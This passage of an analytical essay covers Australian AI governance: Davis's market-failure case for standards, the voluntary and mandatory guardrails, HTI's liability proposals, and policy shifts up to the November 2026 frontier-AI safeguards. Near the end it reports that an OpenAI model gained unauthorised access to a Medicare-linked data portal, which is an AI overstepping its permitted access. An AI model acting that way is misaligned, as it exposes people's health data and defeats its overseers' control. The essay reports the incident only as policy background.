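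The AICD and HTI acknowledge that the research they cite on returns from AI is mixed. Some studies found that 80% of organisations had seen no tangible effect of generative AI on profit, while in a KPMG survey 64% reported real business value, rising to 82% among "AI leaders". None of these figures isolates the effect of governance. Companies that do well with AI may also be richer and better managed, which could explain both their success with AI and their ability to afford a good governance team.

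HTI may be able to start closing this gap with its 2025 survey. Carney and Davis published some governance results that the 2026 guide left out. About 22% of respondents reported an AI strategy, up from 10% in 2023, and no single governance practice reached 30%. With so much variation between companies, HTI could ask the same respondents about AI incidents, cancelled projects and returns, then compare companies of similar size and industry. It could also ask Telstra how many problems each of its councils caught before launch and how many turned up later.

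## The case for regulating AI in Australia, and what the government did

A board can follow HTI's procedures and still know little about the AI it has bought, because the supplier has most of the information. Davis therefore wants both companies and the government to act.

In their May 2023 report, Solomon and Davis wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they were sceptical of bans and moratoria. They also wanted to divide legal duties among the developers who build a system, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. With the biased recruitment software, the developer can test the model on men and women before selling it, the retailer can check who reaches the interview stage, and the recruiter can question a ranking that looks wrong. A law that placed every duty on the developer would not cover a retailer that ignored its own results.

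### The facial recognition model law

Davis, Perry and Santow had already worked out this approach in detail in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Their model law covers a single technology, but its requirements depend on how that technology is used. Anyone who develops or deploys a facial recognition system must first assess how it works, where people will use it, how accurate it is, what decisions will rely on it and whether the people it scans can freely consent. They then rate the risk to human rights as base-level, elevated or high, and the requirements get stricter with each level.

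Companies would rate their own products, so they would have a reason to choose a low rating. To counter this, Davis and colleagues proposed requiring companies to register and publish their assessments, which the regulator and the public could challenge. They also proposed a technical standard with the force of law.

They called moratoria like San Francisco's 2019 restrictions on its police "a limited and blunt instrument", because these can leave many other uses unregulated. A total ban would also stop useful applications, such as those that help blind people. But the model law does prohibit high-risk applications, so Davis objects mainly to banning a whole technology. The prohibition has exceptions for genuine research, for uses the regulator specifically authorises, and for police and security agencies that follow special rules, including a "face warrant" scheme.

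### Why Davis thinks the AI market is failing

In his September 2024 article, Davis made an economic case for common standards, calling the market for AI products "a mess". Buyers often don't know how an AI system works, when they are using one or whether it helps them. This is called information asymmetry, and in 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how it can drive good products out of a market.

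Suppose half the recruitment tools on sale are worth $300,000 a year to a retailer and the other half only $100,000. A retailer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $200,000. A careful supplier that needs $250,000 to cover its testing costs will therefore leave the market. Retailers then realise that only poor tools remain, and they won't pay more than $100,000.

Davis proposes that companies adopt the Voluntary AI Safety Standard or its international equivalent. A company that follows a standard has to document its own AI and ask its suppliers better questions. As more companies do this, he expects suppliers to feel pressure to make their products fit for purpose, and reliable information to become easier for everyone to get.

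His main example is a company that asked his advice on a generative AI service that would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The company feared falling behind its competitors and couldn't choose between vendors. Within 15 minutes, it emerged that the company had no reliable information about the likely benefit to its business and didn't know how its teams were already using generative AI.

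This is a good example of poor governance but a weak one of information asymmetry, because it doesn't show sellers exploiting buyers. No vendor was hiding what the company's staff did, and a vendor could only have guessed at the benefit. The company needed to survey its staff and run a trial before it compared products. A standard might have prompted it to do both, so Davis's advice was probably sound.

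### How often AI projects fail

Davis cites failure rates for AI projects "above 80% by some estimates" as evidence that the market is in trouble, but he doesn't name a source. The figure probably comes from a report that RAND, an American research organisation, had published the month before. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* reports that RAND took the number from other research and that its own study consisted of interviews with 65 experts about the causes of failure. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed the number to RAND's own research, which made it look better supported than it was.

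The interviews are more useful than the percentage. According to Tom's Hardware, projects failed most often because the main people involved had different goals for them. The interviewees were data scientists and engineers, who may be quick to blame management, but their answer fits the company that Davis advised. It gives more support to his view that companies need an AI strategy than to his view that sellers keep buyers uninformed.

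A later study by NANDA, a project at MIT, put the failure rate for AI pilots even higher, at 95%. It drew on 150 interviews with executives, a survey of 350 employees and a review of 300 AI projects. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) pointed out that NANDA was developing technology for networks of AI agents, so it might have an incentive to suggest that current methods don't work, though there was no sign that it had skewed the results.

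Neither percentage is strong evidence of how well the market works. A company that spends $10,000 on a pilot, learns that the tool is useless and cancels a $300,000 contract has made a good decision, even though the project failed. The Governance Institute of Australia also found that organisations were unsure how to measure their return on AI, so many can't say with confidence whether a project failed.

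The possible gains are uncertain too. Davis mentions an estimate that AI and automation could add up to A$600 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. In the same month, the government cited a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia that estimated $45 billion to $115 billion for generative AI alone. The estimates cover different things, and Davis warns readers about hype, but his argument doesn't depend on the larger number.

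### Whether disclosure would fix the market

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers may disclose quality even if no law requires it. A careful supplier that can prove its tool is good will do so, and buyers will then suspect any supplier that stays silent. But this works only if sellers know how good their product is, and if buyers can trust the proof, understand it and notice when it is missing.

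AI often doesn't meet these conditions. A supplier may not know how its recruitment tool will perform on a particular retailer's applicants, and a small retailer may not understand the test results it receives. Standards can help because they let buyers compare products using a common test and let independent auditors check suppliers' claims. A document that only lists the supplier's policies would help much less.

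Disclosure to buyers also does little for people outside the sale. The retailer may be happy with software that fills vacancies quickly, even if its bias harms the women it rejects. Better information protects those women only if the retailer cares about the bias or the law makes it act. Davis's economic argument therefore works best for hidden defects that hurt the buyer. The case for binding rules is stronger for harm to third parties, and it doesn't depend on buyers being naive.

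### The ten guardrails

The Australian Government released the voluntary standard in September 2024 together with a proposal for mandatory rules. Both versions had ten guardrails, and only the last one differed in substance:

1. Make someone accountable for AI and plan how to comply with the law.
2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards.
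5. Make sure people can oversee a system and intervene.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the outcome.
8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Consult stakeholders (voluntary version), or assess and certify compliance (mandatory version).

Davis's argument depends most on the guardrail about sharing information in the supply chain, because it would have made sellers tell buyers more. Certification also matters to his argument, because any company can claim to follow a voluntary standard, and that claim is a weak signal unless somebody checks it.

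The mandatory version would have applied only to developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. In its proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) favoured defining "high-risk" by principles instead of a fixed list. An organisation would consider how an intended or foreseeable use could harm society, particular groups, or people's rights, health, safety or legal position, and how severe and widespread the harm could be. The department gave parcel delivery and weather monitoring as examples of low-risk uses. Davis expected the definition to cover any system with a legal effect, perhaps including recruitment tools.

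General-purpose models don't fit this scheme well because their developers can't foresee every use. The same model can write a menu or a medical referral. The department wanted a separate definition for these models so the guardrails would cover them. This departs from the principle of regulating uses, but the developer is often the only party able to test the model itself.

The department offered three ways to write the guardrails into law. Parliament could add them to existing laws one field at a time. It could pass a framework act that defined the guardrails once, then amend existing laws so that current regulators could enforce them. Or it could pass a single AI act covering the whole economy. The choice mattered most to companies that operate in several fields. Under the first option, a supermarket chain that also sells insurance might face different versions of the same rule.

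### What HTI asked for

In HTI's October 2024 submission, which Davis did not sign, Farthing and colleagues accepted either a framework act or a single AI act if carefully drafted. They took no position on the government's overall mix of technology-neutral and technology-specific reform. They wanted to base the definition of risk on international human rights law, which already has settled definitions of many harms and a method for weighing them against commercial interests. They also wanted to count a system's public benefits when assessing it.

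Their liability proposals would have changed more for companies. A person responsible for a decision made with AI would be presumed legally liable for its impact unless they could show otherwise. People with an existing legal claim could add a breach of the guardrails to it, under what HTI calls a "piggy-back" provision. A woman suing the retailer for discrimination could then argue in the same case that it had failed to test its software. In return, companies that complied in good faith would face less liability and get preference in government contracts.

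Farthing and colleagues proposed two more mandatory guardrails: a plan for safely shutting down high-risk systems, and consultation with stakeholders. The voluntary standard already included consultation, so HTI was partly asking the government to make its own advice binding.

### The objection that existing law should come first

The most influential objection came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In August 2025 it recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. It argued that new AI rules should be a last resort because they could duplicate old ones and discourage useful investment.

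The Commission's sequence is close to the order of reform that Davis, Farthing and Santow had proposed to the government in 2023, so HTI can't easily dismiss it. The two disagree mainly about how much of the checking the government had already done. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had concluded in 2024 that the current system was "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. The best reply to the Commission is that a review without a deadline also has drawbacks, because existing law can be slow, as it was with Robodebt.

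Cost is a more practical objection. A bank can spread the cost of testing and record-keeping over millions of customers, while a firm of 20 people can't. Limiting the guardrails to high-risk settings would have spared most small firms, and Farthing and colleagues wanted to require only "reasonable steps" and give smaller businesses extra guidance. But a small recruitment agency would still have had to work out whether its software was high-risk, and could have needed legal advice to do so.

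### Whether voluntary standards are enough

Solomon and Davis wrote in 2023 that voluntary action does little to change behaviour. A year later Davis urged companies to immediately adopt a voluntary standard that HTI says it helped develop.

The two positions are partly compatible. In the same article, Davis asked the government to speed up law reform, and he never presented the standard as a substitute for it. A company can benefit from listing its AI systems even if its competitors don't. In September 2024 companies also had reason to expect binding rules, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told them that using the standard would help them prepare.

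His claim about pressure on vendors is harder to reconcile with the 2023 report. A few careful customers won't make a global software company change its product, so the pressure depends on many companies adopting the standard, and Solomon and Davis had given reasons to doubt that they would. HTI's late 2025 survey suggests those doubts were justified, since governance practices were still uncommon more than a year after the standard came out. Government purchasing rules could create the pressure without a general AI law, since a vendor that wants public contracts would have to comply.

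### From ten guardrails to six practices

In October 2025 the government replaced the voluntary standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices. Organisations should decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor systems, and maintain human control. The shorter list is easier for a small firm to follow, but supply-chain disclosure, the part most relevant to Davis's argument, is no longer listed separately.

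The government then rejected a standalone AI law in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan came with about $30 million for an AI Safety Institute that would advise the government on the technology and on whether new laws were needed, according to *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation*. Some companies had adopted the voluntary standard to prepare for mandatory guardrails, which the government no longer planned to introduce.

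The government changed direction again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* calls this a significant shift from earlier reliance on voluntary instruments. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the standards, and the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The plan includes rules on data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creative workers. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* says the standards are broader than the 2024 guardrails and not a reboot of them.

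A joint parliamentary committee was also examining AI. Its remit emphasised productivity and barriers to adoption but included consumer protection and the adequacy of existing law, and its report was due on 30 November 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). After the committee questioned executives from American AI companies, the computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote that it should have asked harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 21 October the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied those questions. Legislators, like buyers, may need outside help to question the companies that know most about AI.

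### The November 2026 proposals

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies that develop frontier AI, the most advanced models. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

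The announcement followed a security breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September after OpenAI reported the incident, and it has accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that legislation should follow in early 2027 and that the government has not yet specified the civil penalties. So far, the safeguards are a government commitment and create no new legal duties for companies.

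Davis doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the October 2025 guidance, the National AI Plan or the 2026 proposals. The November safeguards only partly fit his case. They are binding, and independent evaluation could reveal faults that a developer would prefer not to disclose. But they apply to the developers of the most advanced models, while the 2023 report called for duties on deployers and users too. Incident reports would go to the government, and the announced measures include no duty to inform customers. A retailer choosing recruitment software would still have to ask the supplier for its test results, and the supplier could refuse.
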